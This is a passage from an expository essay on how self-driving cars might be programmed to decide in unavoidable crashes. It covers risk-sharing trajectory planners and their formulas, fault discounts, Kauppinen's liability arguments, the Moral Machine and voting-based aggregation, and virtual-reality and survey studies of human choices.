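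No list of rules will cover every situation, as Goodall argued. Encodings that always return a least-bad option still produce a sensible command when the rules have a gap. It is harder to deal with errors in perception, because a rule can only act on what the car detects. A rule that puts pedestrians first won't protect a person lying in the road if the software has classified them as a plastic bag. The software outputs probabilities, so an engineer must decide how high a probability is needed before the car crosses a solid line to avoid something. That threshold should probably be lower for a possible person than for a possible bag.

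A ranking makes conflicts easy to handle, but people disagree about what the ranking should be. Even in simple cases, the proposals for cars contradict each other. Suppose a child runs out from between parked vans. If the car brakes in its lane, it will probably kill her. If it swerves, it will hit a slow oncoming car and probably bruise the driver.

The car swerves under Goodall's rules, because injury is preferable to death, and under Gerdes and Thornton's, because hitting a pedestrian ranks as worse than hitting a vehicle. It stays in its lane under a rulebook that ranks fault highest and under the duty-of-care approach, because the oncoming driver has done nothing wrong. The German act seems to favour swerving, as it gives priority to protecting life. The commission's ban on sacrificing uninvolved people might count against swerving, although bruising someone hardly counts as sacrificing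 them.

Gerdes would reply that the car can't know the driver will escape with a bruise. That reply is good when the likely injuries are similar, because small differences in the estimates are mostly noise, but it is much weaker here, where speed and common sense both suggest a large difference. A duty-of-care rule with an exception for large differences would probably satisfy more people, but it would need the harm estimates that the original rule was designed to avoid.

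Censi and colleagues think engineers should not settle such questions. They want national or global regulations, based on informed public debate, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability. They would leave the rest to manufacturers. The British act and the EU regulation do not specify whether the car should swerve for the child, so for now the manufacturer decides.

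## Measuring harm and sharing out risk

The case for swerving to save the child is that she would probably die if the car hit her, while the oncoming driver would probably escape with a bruise. To act on that difference, a planner needs a number for the harm each collision would do. A designer could then simply have the car take the trajectory with the lowest total risk, as in the bus example.

Goodall objects that a car programmed to minimize harm would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, because the helmeted rider would suffer less. For the same reason, it would hit the car with the better safety rating and, if the designer measures harm in money, the cheaper car. This makes targets of people who paid for protection and gives riders a reason not to wear helmets.

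Better data would make it easier for a car to discriminate by sex and age. Goodall cites an analysis of fatal American crashes in which, when two drivers collided, a woman was 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car that could recognise faces could use these figures to steer towards young men. This might well reduce deaths, but many people would still find it disturbing.

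The usual remedy is to leave such facts out of the harm estimate. German and EU law already rule out weighting by personal characteristics, but a helmet or a safety rating is not obviously a personal characteristic, so the designer has to decide whether to leave those out. Doing so makes the estimate of who will be hurt less accurate, but it avoids penalising people for their precautions.

### Estimating harm from crash records

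At the Technical University of Munich, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built a planner that makes this trade and described it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). The journal version (2023) presents the planner as a way to distribute risk fairly among road users.

The planner samples many trajectories from the car's current position and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. It sets aside those that are too risky and gives each of the rest a penalty score. The car carries out the first step of the trajectory with the lowest score, and then the planner repeats the process.

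The collision probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. It takes a map and up to two seconds of past movement as input. For each tenth of a second ahead, it outputs a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty around it. The probability of a collision at that moment is roughly the share of the spread that falls within the space the car would occupy. This estimate accounts only for prediction errors, not for the possibility that the car has misidentified something or will fail to follow its planned path.

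The harm estimate starts from $\Delta v$, the sudden change in velocity that a crash causes. For road user $A$ in a collision with road user $B$,

$$\Delta v_A = v_{\text{close}}\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B},\qquad v_{\text{close}} = \sqrt{v_B^2+v_A^2-2\cos(\alpha)\,v_A v_B}$$

where $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed and $\alpha$ is the angle between the two directions of travel. The closing speed $v_{\text{close}}$ is the speed at which the two approach each other, and the fraction divides it between them according to mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary cyclist at 10 m/s, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kg, the cyclist's velocity changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by only 0.6 m/s. An S-shaped curve then converts the change into harm:

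$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Geisslinger and his colleagues fitted the coefficients to crash records from the US road safety agency, with one curve for people inside vehicles and a steeper one for pedestrians and cyclists. The term $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. $H$ is the probability that the crash causes an injury of grade 3 ("serious") or worse on the Abbreviated Injury Scale.

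In the crash records, crashes on the driver's side looked worse than the same crashes on the passenger's side, because there is always someone in the driver's seat and the passenger seat is often empty. A planner trained on the raw figures would have learned to hit cars on the passenger's side, so the team made the two sides count equally.

If harm is measured as the probability of serious injury, a crash that only bruises people scores close to zero, so the twenty bruises that outweighed a life in the bus example would hardly count. The measure also counts a death the same as a serious fracture. Geisslinger and colleagues chose to treat them equally because they did not want to decide in general whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. As a result, the score can't express Goodall's rule that injury is preferable to death.

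The model also ignores how many people are in a vehicle. In his doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) explains that a car cannot know this. A full bus therefore counts as one road user, like a car with only a driver.

The formula leaves out helmets and safety ratings but includes mass. In a given crash, the occupants of a heavy car undergo a smaller change in velocity than those of a light one, so hitting them still appears less harmful. This effect partly cancels out because the velocity changes of the two vehicles always add up to the closing speed, and any reduction for the heavy car's occupants means an equal increase for the people in the self-driving car.

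### A limit on acceptable risk

A trajectory lasts several seconds, and the risk to each person changes along the way. The planner records only the highest value:

$$R(u) = \max_t\; p(t)\,H(t)$$

Here $u$ is the trajectory, $p(t)$ is the collision probability at time $t$ and $H(t)$ is the harm if the collision happens then. Adding up the values would count the same possible collision many times.

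The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, partly by testing whether each one exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, $R_{\max}$. If a car is behind a group of cyclists and overtaking them would exceed $R_{\max}$, it stays behind. The planner always chooses from the highest level that contains a trajectory, so it still produces a command when every trajectory exceeds $R_{\max}$, which it could not do if the limit were a hard constraint.

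The level also determines the cost function. For valid trajectories, the planner adds together the costs of risk, slow progress and discomfort. When no trajectory is valid, it uses only the cost of risk. The planner then acts as a crash policy, although the same risk formula also influences ordinary driving.

Geisslinger and colleagues do not give a value for $R_{\max}$. They point out that speed limits already reflect a judgement about how much risk is acceptable in return for mobility, and they want society to debate the value openly. A follow-up, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making* (2023), tries to derive one by comparing self-driving cars with other means of transport. In its simulations, lower limits reduced the risks. But a very low limit would rule out most ordinary driving, so the car would often ignore progress and comfort altogether.

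### Four principles for sharing out risk

The risk cost combines four principles, because each one alone leads to bad choices. The Bayes principle is utilitarian and minimises total risk. The equality principle minimises the differences between people's risks. The maximin principle, which Geisslinger and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the worst harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is. Geisslinger's dissertation illustrates how each of these can go wrong with a choice between two options for two people:

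| Principle | What it chooses | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other is safe | Each has a 50% chance of harm 0.6 |
| Equality | Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other is safe |
| Maximin | Both are certain to be hurt, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Each has a 50% chance of harm 1.0 |

The equality case is the most striking, since both people would be far better off with the rejected option. For $n$ road users, the three costs are

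$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j| \qquad J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}$$

$J_B$ is the average risk and $J_E$ is the average difference between two people's risks. $J_M$ contains no probability, so it would normally be much larger than the others. The exponent $\gamma$, which is at least 1, shrinks it to a similar size.

The last principle is responsibility. Each person $i$ gets a discount $r_i$ between 0 and just under 1, depending on how far he or she is responsible for the danger. The full risk cost is

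$$J_{\text{Risk}} = \frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i (1-r_i)\,R_i + w_E J_E + w_M J_M$$

where each $w$ is a weight. With a discount of 0.6, a person's risk counts for only 40% of its normal value in the total, though it still counts in full towards equality and the worst case.

This is the version in Geisslinger's dissertation, slightly rearranged. The formula in the preprint has a misprint that subtracts the Bayes cost from itself. The preprint's definition of the responsibility term also lacks the division by $n$. Taken literally, with three road users and a discount of 0.6, that definition would give the guilty person's risk a negative weight of $\tfrac{1}{3}-0.6$ in the total. Raising his risk would then lower that part of the cost, which would favour manoeuvres that endanger him. Geisslinger warns against this in the dissertation, since the aim is to settle trade-offs and not to punish anyone.

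To find out who is responsible, the planner calculates each road user's reachable set, which is the area they could physically and legally reach at each moment. If a collision would happen outside a cyclist's reachable set, the cyclist must be breaking a rule to get there and so receives a discount. Under the same method, the vehicle behind is responsible for a rear-end collision. People in motor vehicles also get a small discount, however well they behave, because their vehicles create most of the danger on the road. Geisslinger leaves the size of these discounts to future research.

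### A cyclist in the car's path

An invented example shows how the terms interact. A cyclist rides through a red light into the path of a self-driving car with one occupant. The car can either brake in its lane, which may not save the cyclist, or swerve towards an oncoming car. All weights are 1 and $\gamma$ is 10.

| | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car's occupant | 0.03 | 0.10 |
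| Risk to the cyclist | 0.15 | 0 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 0.10 |
| Worst harm | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bayes cost | 0.060 | 0.067 |
| Equality cost | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| Maximin cost | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| **Cost without discount** | **0.161** | **0.133** |
| Discount of 0.6 for the cyclist | −0.030 | 0 |
| **Cost with discount** | **0.131** | **0.133** |

Total risk favours braking, while equality and the worst case favour swerving. Together, the three criteria make the car swerve. The discount is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, or 0.03 when averaged over the three people, and it is just enough to make the car brake instead.

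The result is sensitive to the size of the discounts. With any discount below about 0.55, the car would still swerve, and nobody has established whether running a red light deserves 0.5 or 0.6. The table also leaves out the small discount for people in motor vehicles. If the occupant and the oncoming driver each get a discount of 0.1, the costs become 0.130 for braking and 0.127 for swerving, so the car swerves again.

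The maximin cost hardly matters here, because raising a moderate harm to the tenth power makes it tiny. The cost grows quickly only near the top of the scale, where a harm of 0.9 would add 0.35, more than everything else in the table combined for either option. With an exponent this large, the principle does little for the worst-off person unless a crash is almost certain to injure them seriously.

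A more serious defect is that the equality cost can make the car endanger someone without helping anyone else, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose the swerving car could also pass closer to the cyclist, which would raise his risk from 0 to 0.05 and help nobody. The Bayes cost would rise from 0.067 to 0.083, but the equality cost would fall from 0.067 to 0.033. With equal weights, the total would fall, so the car would pass closer. By the formulas above, this can happen with any number of people whenever the equality weight is more than half the Bayes weight.

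Geisslinger later estimated weights from an online survey. Its nine questions described people by their probability and degree of harm, without mentioning traffic, and participants chose between two options in each. The answers of 247 people gave average weights of 53.5% for Bayes, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. These weights avoid levelling down, except when the person with the lowest risk also has a fault discount above about 0.56.

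The three principles fitted the answers fairly well. Some combination of weights could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% for random answers. But individual weights varied widely, and four-fifths of the participants were men, mostly young and mostly German. In the cyclist example, using the survey weights and no discount gives 0.0441 for braking and 0.0435 for swerving, a difference much smaller than any plausible error in the risk estimates.

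### The simulation results

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing planning software. The scenarios cover towns, country roads and motorways in several countries. Some are recordings of real traffic, and others were made by hand to be dangerous. They compared the ethical planner, with equal weights, to a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that did not consider risk.

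Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group of road users. The two planners that considered risk, one ethical and one selfish, both put everyone in less danger than the standard planner. The ethical planner's car faced about the same risk as the selfish planner's, while other road users faced much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in vehicles because a collision hurts them more.

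The simulated crashes support this less clearly. Crashes caused similar total harm to other road users under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence that cyclists benefit then comes mainly from the planner's own risk estimates. The harm from the crashes was also calculated rather than based on an independent measure of injury.

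The other vehicles followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. One might slowly run into the back of it, for example, when a real driver would have stopped. Because the other vehicles could not avoid a collision, it made no sense to hold them responsible, so the test left out the responsibility principle. The discount that decided the cyclist example therefore did not affect the results.

The scenarios are also much harder than normal driving. In a 2023 competition that used CommonRoad scenarios, the winning software solved only 36% of them in one phase and 50% in the next. The three planners' results can be used to rank them, but not to predict how many injuries each would cause on real roads.

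TUM (2023) announced that it would try the software on a research vehicle called EDGAR. The published code would need to be faster for that. According to TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, the page that accompanies the code, running all 2,000 scenarios takes about 48 hours on ten parallel threads with a graphics processor. Geisslinger estimates that this involves planning around a million trajectories, so each takes well over a second, although that probably includes some time for recording the results.

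### Risk from other people's point of view

The car estimates all the risks in this planner itself, based on its own uncertainty about everyone else. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that other people may reasonably see the same situation differently. For example, a self-driving car that comes out of another driver's blind spot and cuts in front of her may have calculated the gap precisely, but she has only just noticed the car and doesn't know what it will do next.

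They also say that the Munich planner ignores how much worse a collision can be for one side than the other. This seems wrong, since the planner's harm formula gives very different harm values for a cyclist and a car in the same crash. Their point about uncertainty is sound.

Their own planner estimates two risks for each nearby road user. One depends on how uncertain the car is about that person's movements, and the other on how uncertain that person probably is about the car's. The car can minimise an egoistic cost $J_e$, made up of the risks from its own point of view, or an altruistic cost $J_a$, made up of the risks from everyone else's. The collective cost is the average of the two:

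$$J_c = \frac{J_e + J_a}{2}$$

In every version the planner weighs this cost against making good progress.

Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 CommonRoad scenarios of junctions, merging and motorway driving. They ran each scenario once with an egoistic car and three times each with a collective and an altruistic car, assuming that other road users were slightly, moderately or very uncertain about the car. Compared with the egoistic car, the collective car took on 7.45% to 8.71% more risk and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.28%. The altruistic car produced the highest overall risk because it took on so much itself.

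The collective car was only sometimes more cautious than the egoistic one. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers had a good idea of what it would do, but slowed down and merged behind them when they were less certain. At a junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited.

As in the Munich study, the other vehicles did not react. This matters more here because one of the main dangers of surprising drivers is that they may brake or swerve suddenly. The percentages are the car's own estimates of how much less reason other people would have to worry about it, and do not measure a reduction in injuries. The researchers also chose the levels of uncertainty by hand, since there are few good models of how well people predict a self-driving car. A real car would have to work out whether the cyclist ahead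 has noticed it.

### Weighting people's claims to safety

Another approach, Ethical Valence Theory, starts from people's claims on the car and weights them openly. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), who set it out in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, reject the idea that a car can be a moral agent. In their view, designers only need to make the car's behaviour acceptable to the people it affects.

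Every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger the worse their injuries would be. A valence is an extra weight on that claim, reflecting what the public considers acceptable. A profile is the rule for deciding between competing claims. For example, the "risk-averse altruist" profile protects the person with the highest valence unless this would put the car's passenger in severe danger.

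In normal driving, the valence increases the penalty for coming close to someone with a strong claim, so the car slows down or leaves more room. If the software predicts that every possible action ends in a collision, it stops considering progress and compares expected harms. It calculates harm by multiplying a person's change in velocity by a constant that represents their vulnerability. Unlike the Munich curve, this formula makes harm proportional to the change in velocity, so many small knocks can add up to a large total.

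Evans and colleagues offer three rules for the final choice. The utilitarian one picks the action $a$ that minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,h_i(a)$$

where $h_i$ is the expected harm to person $i$ and $w_i$ is the valence. In the cyclist example, if the risks stand in for expected harms and everyone has the same valence, the car brakes, since the total is 0.18 instead of 0.20. A valence of 1.2 for the cyclist is enough to make it swerve. The egalitarian rule multiplies the harms by a measure of how unevenly they fall, and this favours swerving even with equal valences.

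The contractarian rule, based on Rawls, first excludes actions that break the traffic code or endanger people who had no part in creating the situation. From the remaining actions, it chooses the one that minimises the largest expected harm while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. The largest expected harm is 0.15 if the car brakes and 0.10 if it swerves, but swerving into the oncoming lane is probably excluded on both grounds, so the car brakes. This comes close to the duty-of-care approach, though the underlying theory is different.

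The valences are the most questionable part. Evans and colleagues suggest that they could depend on the type of road user, age group or gender, and one of their sample rules makes an exception for children. That exception would conflict with the German and EU bans on weighting by personal characteristics, though it might well be popular. A valence that favours the passenger would conflict with the EU rule against prioritising occupants. A valence for pedestrians and cyclists is easier to defend, as long as the harm formula has not already counted their vulnerability. Evans and colleagues propose calibrating the weights on a standard set of cases, but report no tests of how the rules perform.

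### Judging who is at fault

The fault discount relies on an ethical argument that the philosopher Antti Kauppinen develops in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020). In his example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of a truck, too close for the driver to stop. She can hit the three of them or steer onto the footpath, where a man called Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not steer towards Sven, even though doing so would put one life at risk instead of three.

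He claims that the students are liable, meaning that making them bear the harm would not wrong them. He doesn't claim that they deserve to be hit. They freely did something they could have known was dangerous, and they had a reasonable alternative. It would be unfair to make Sven, who took no such risk, bear the harm from their choice.

A discount reproduces this judgement only when the group is small enough. If the four people face equal danger and only total risk counts, the car spares Sven when $3(1-r)$ is less than 1, which requires a discount above two-thirds. With ten students instead of three, it would have to be above 0.9. Since the discount must stay below 1, a large enough group will always outweigh Sven. People will disagree about whether this is a flaw or a sensible limit on how much fault should matter.

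Kauppinen's main objection is that the car can't find out who is liable. In his second case, three marathon runners follow a misleading sign off the closed course, jump over a barrier and land in front of a car. Everything else is the same as in the first case, but the runners had good reason to think the road was clear. They are therefore not liable, and the driver should now steer towards the one pedestrian. A reachable set can't distinguish the runners from the students, because traffic law doesn't allow either group to be in the road there.

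People often make this distinction using clothing, behaviour and knowledge of local events. Kauppinen thinks present and near-future cars can't do this in real time, and therefore can't apply the right principle. He sees this as a reason, though not a decisive one, to restrict self-driving cars where they mix closely with people. The injustice in some crashes has to be weighed against the lives the cars would save overall.

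Geisslinger and colleagues accept that a careless pedestrian differs from one running for his life, and that their software can't tell them apart. They reply that perfect solutions will probably never exist, but that this is no reason to leave ethics out of the software. They also note that human drivers in emergencies mostly act on instinct. This weakens Kauppinen's comparison, since he assumes a driver who understands why the runners are there but has no time to brake.

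The reply is a good defence of ethical programming in general but a weaker one of the fault discount, which the designers could leave out while keeping everything else. A cautious version might apply the discount only where an innocent explanation is unlikely, and keep it small even then. This would still sometimes penalise a person who had a good excuse, but with no discount the car would sometimes run over Sven.

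Kauppinen's other proposal requires no judgement about strangers. Suppose Jerry's well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control through a freak accident. It can hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry has done nothing blameworthy, but he is slightly liable because he chose to use a heavy, fast machine that he knew might endanger others. Janey made no comparable choice, so she is not liable. A human driver might be allowed to save herself in this situation, but the programmer is a third party with no special duty to Jerry, so by default the software should put more of the risk on him. Because Jerry's liability is so slight, Kauppinen also considers letting the car choose at random with set odds.

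Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued that someone like Jerry is merely unlucky, since he did the same as every other user. Kauppinen answers that bad luck frees him from blame but not from liability. Kauppinen's argument is fairly convincing for an adult who could easily have taken the train, but not for a child in the back seat, who made no choice, or for someone with no other way to reach a hospital. The car would need information about who its passengers are and why they are travelling, so the problem of judging responsibility would arise again for the people inside it.

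## Learning from human moral judgements

Engineers can't look up the correct size of a fault discount, or how much the worst-off person should count against the total. One way to set these numbers is to ask members of the public to score the outcomes of described crashes, or pick the better of two. A program then searches for the weights that best reproduce their answers. Geisslinger's survey of 247 people estimated three weights this way. With more answers, the same method can cover dozens of features of a crash and produce a decision rule that nobody wrote by hand.

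Goodall's second phase uses this idea, with scorers who are under no time pressure. He credits an earlier version to Hibbard, who proposed that a machine could calculate people's moral weights by polling them about a wide range of hypothetical situations.

### The Moral Machine

The largest set of answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. In each session, visitors saw 13 scenes in which a self-driving car's brakes had failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, and each option killed one group and spared another. In one scene, the car must kill either pedestrians crossing on a green light, who include a female doctor and a cat, or its passengers, who include a male executive, two elderly people and a girl.

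*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed nine factors: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues proposed these preferences as a basis for discussing universal machine ethics, even if policymakers did not adopt them.

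The three preferences are less universal than they seem. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* reports that in the experiment's Eastern group of countries, the preference for sparing the young was weaker than the preference for sparing pedestrians who were crossing legally. In the Southern group, the preference for sparing people of high social status was nearly as strong as that for sparing the young. A carmaker that programmed the strongest local preferences into its cars would therefore come close to selling cars in Southern countries that spare executives before homeless people.

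Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from the design of the experiment. The site asked visitors to choose between, for example, a man and a woman, and didn't let them answer that the car should ignore the difference. When Bigman and Gray revised the design, the preference for inequality did not persist. Awad and colleagues' method can detect indifference in principle, since visitors who don't care should split evenly. But someone who thinks a car should never consider age may still click to save the child because she has to choose, and her click looks the same as that of someone who wants cars to target the old.

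The Moral Machine's scenes also leave out most of what makes a crash decision hard. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that the experiment assumed the car recognised every character with complete certainty and knew exactly who would die. The scenes had no minor injuries and no people in other vehicles, so they could not include a case where a car must either hit a child who runs out between parked vans or bruise an oncoming driver.

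These limits matter less if the aim is only to describe what people think. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad said this was the original purpose. But he and two of his co-authors also helped write a proposal for using the answers to make decisions.

### From 1.3 million voters to one formula

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argue that because philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing, a machine should use the best available substitute, an aggregate of people's opinions. Their data are 18,254,285 Moral Machine comparisons by 1,303,778 voters, about 14 each.

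The system describes each option by 23 numbers. They record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 character types, and how many there are in total. For each voter $i$, the program learns a list of 23 weights, $\beta_i$. Multiplying each feature of an option by its weight and adding up the results gives that voter's typical rating of the option. Because people are inconsistent, the model adds some random variation to each rating. The probability that voter $i$ prefers option $x$ to option $z$ is then

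$$P_i(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i^{\top}(x - z)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve that turns a difference in ratings into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84%, and a difference of 3 gives 99.9%. The program picks the weights that make the voter's actual answers as probable as possible.

A car could not consult 1.3 million models in a split second, so Noothigattu and colleagues average them in advance:

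$$\bar\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i$$

In an emergency, the car would compute $\bar\beta^{\top}x$ for each available option and take the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues call this voting because of a theorem about voting rules. Different rules can choose different winners from the same ballots, and people disagree about which is fairest. The researchers prove that, if society's preferences follow the averaged model, the option with the highest rating wins or ties under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so the designer does not have to choose among them.

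The theorem applies only after the averaging, and the averaging can override a majority. Suppose three voters rate $x$ above $z$ by 1, 1 and −3, so two of the three prefer $x$. Their probabilities of choosing $x$ are 84%, 84% and 0.1%, which average to 56%, so $x$ also wins if we account for each voter's uncertainty. But the third voter's extreme weights pull the average difference down to −0.33, so the car picks $z$.

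In practice, the averaged model and a much slower calculation with the individual voter models seem to disagree rarely. On 3,000 test cases, they chose the same option in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. This is good evidence that the shortcut loses little, but it doesn't show that the models describe the voters, because both calculations used the same learned weights. Each voter's model has 23 weights, but a typical voter gave only about 14 answers, so many different sets of weights would fit those answers equally well.

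Noothigattu and colleagues could check the learning step only on artificial voters, whose true weights they knew. With ten features, the system found the right winner in 84.3% of cases when it had 30 comparisons per voter, and in 92.4% when it had 100. They accept that 14 comparisons per voter may be too few. They cite later work that improved the predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's weights.

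They also expect much of the noise from careless or ill-informed answers to cancel out. Averaging removes random errors, but not a prejudice that most voters share. Asking fewer people more questions may work better. Some of the same researchers applied the method to a charity in Pittsburgh that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees took part, many answering up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted roughly 90% of their choices.

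The system is meant for cases that neither good driving nor the law can settle, much like Goodall's second phase. In Europe, the law would also exclude much of its input. Many of the 20 character types differ only in sex, age, fitness or occupation, which German and EU rules forbid cars from considering, and the EU also forbids cars from putting their passengers first. The remaining preferences are roughly for killing fewer people, killing animals rather than people, and killing those who crossed illegally rather than those who did not. A committee could have written these down without consulting a million voters, though the votes give some idea of how much weight each preference should have.

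### Choices at the wheel

Clicking on a diagram is very different from driving, so researchers at the University of Osnabrück used virtual reality headsets to put people in the driver's seat of a simulated car.

*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which participants saw two obstacles, one in each lane, and had to choose which to hit. The obstacles were drawn at random from objects, animals and people. A model that gave each kind of obstacle a single number, interpreted as the value of its life, described the choices well. A car's planner could use such numbers directly in its cost function. But Sütfeld and colleagues also ask what a car should do if it can either kill a dog almost certainly or take a 5% risk of injuring a person. Choices between collisions that are sure to happen can't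 answer this unless people weigh a risk in proportion to its probability.

Participants made less consistent choices when they had much less time to decide. Sütfeld and colleagues see this as a reason to let software decide, since it does not panic. It is also a reason not to train the software on emergency reactions, because some of them are mistakes.

Pressure may change the direction of people's choices as well as their consistency. Sütfeld and colleagues describe an experiment by Suter and Hertwig in which participants had to either answer within eight seconds or deliberate for three minutes. In the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, those in a hurry were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. In another study, about 10% of people who read the footbridge story endorsed pushing the stranger, but up to 70% pushed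 the stranger in virtual reality.

People's choices in traffic dilemmas seem to depend less on how the dilemma is presented. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with written descriptions in two studies of road dilemmas and found largely the same choices, possibly because steering into someone feels less personal than pushing them off a bridge in either format.

Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, gave 189 participants four seconds to choose a lane at 36 km/h. When one lane held one adult and the other held two, only seven participants hit the pair. Participants also tended to spare the younger of two people. The researchers included kneeling adults of a child's height to check that participants were not just avoiding smaller figures, and participants still spared the child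 more often.

In another set of trials, a group stood in the road and one adult stood on the pavement. Most participants drove onto the pavement to save the group, even when it contained only two people. Under the duty-of-care approach, a car should not do this. In Kauppinen's example, the driver must not steer towards Sven on the footpath to save three students. A car trained on the participants' choices would learn to endanger bystanders who had kept out of the traffic.

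In the last trials, participants had to choose between driving off a cliff and hitting a group of two to seven people. About half were willing to sacrifice themselves even for the smallest groups, and a clear majority did so once the group reached five. These results probably overstate how many people would sacrifice themselves on a real road, because driving off a virtual cliff is harmless. Some participants also thought the car was too slow to kill anyone, and one said he had hit the group for that reason.

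The people most opposed to trading one life for another may be missing from the data. Fifteen people dropped out because they felt sick or objected to the experiment, and some of them were uncomfortable about hitting the figures at all. Those who remained had an average age of 24, and two-thirds were men.

Faulhaber and colleagues think their findings could guide the programming of self-driving cars, but warn that copying human behaviour may commit the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what is right from what people do. They also note that German law forbids weighing one life against another, which most of their participants did.

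### Approving of a car and buying it

People's answers also depend on whether they are judging a car or choosing one to ride in. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and averaged only 23% when there was just one.

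Participants imagined riding in a self-driving car with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy it, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In another survey, participants divided 100 points between several kinds of programming. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy themselves.

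Participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring every car to minimise deaths. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation might cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying cars that prevent ordinary crashes. The worry is reasonable, because ordinary crashes are much more common than dilemmas. But participants were stating their intentions in 2015, when almost nobody had ridden in a self-driving car, and Bonnefon and colleagues say that attitudes may change. Robotaxi passengers also buy a ride instead of a car, and may think little about the car's crash policy.

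If people disagree about how much a car should protect its passengers, each owner could choose. In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that sets how the car weighs its passengers' lives against other people's, from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. This would make the owner responsible for the choice, as a human driver is now, and leave the manufacturer responsible only for carrying it out. In the voting system, this would mean that each car uses its owner's $\beta_i$ instead of the average.

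Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller had already argued, in a paper first published online in 2016, that letting owners choose would leave everyone worse off. As an invented example, suppose the million people in a city ride and walk equally often, and 100 times a year a car must kill either its one occupant or two pedestrians. If every knob is set to egoistic, 200 people die each year. If every car minimises deaths, 100 die, so everyone's risk is halved. But whatever the others do, any one person can remove her risk as an occupant by setting her own knob to egoistic, and almost all the extra people killed will be others. Everyone therefore has a reason to do this, and the city ends up with 200 deaths a year. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose one setting on all cars.

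The argument is strong if people are sometimes occupants and sometimes pedestrians. It is weaker for someone who drives everywhere and is safer in the city of egoists. That person would have to accept the mandatory setting out of fairness, which seems to be its best justification, since a pedestrian without a car has no knob to turn. EU law has already ruled out the egoistic end of the scale.

### The Ethical Decision Head

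A newer approach borrows the method that developers use to tune chatbots to people's preferences. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. People can't judge millions of trials, so developers train a reward model on a limited set of human comparisons, and this model then scores the program's actions.

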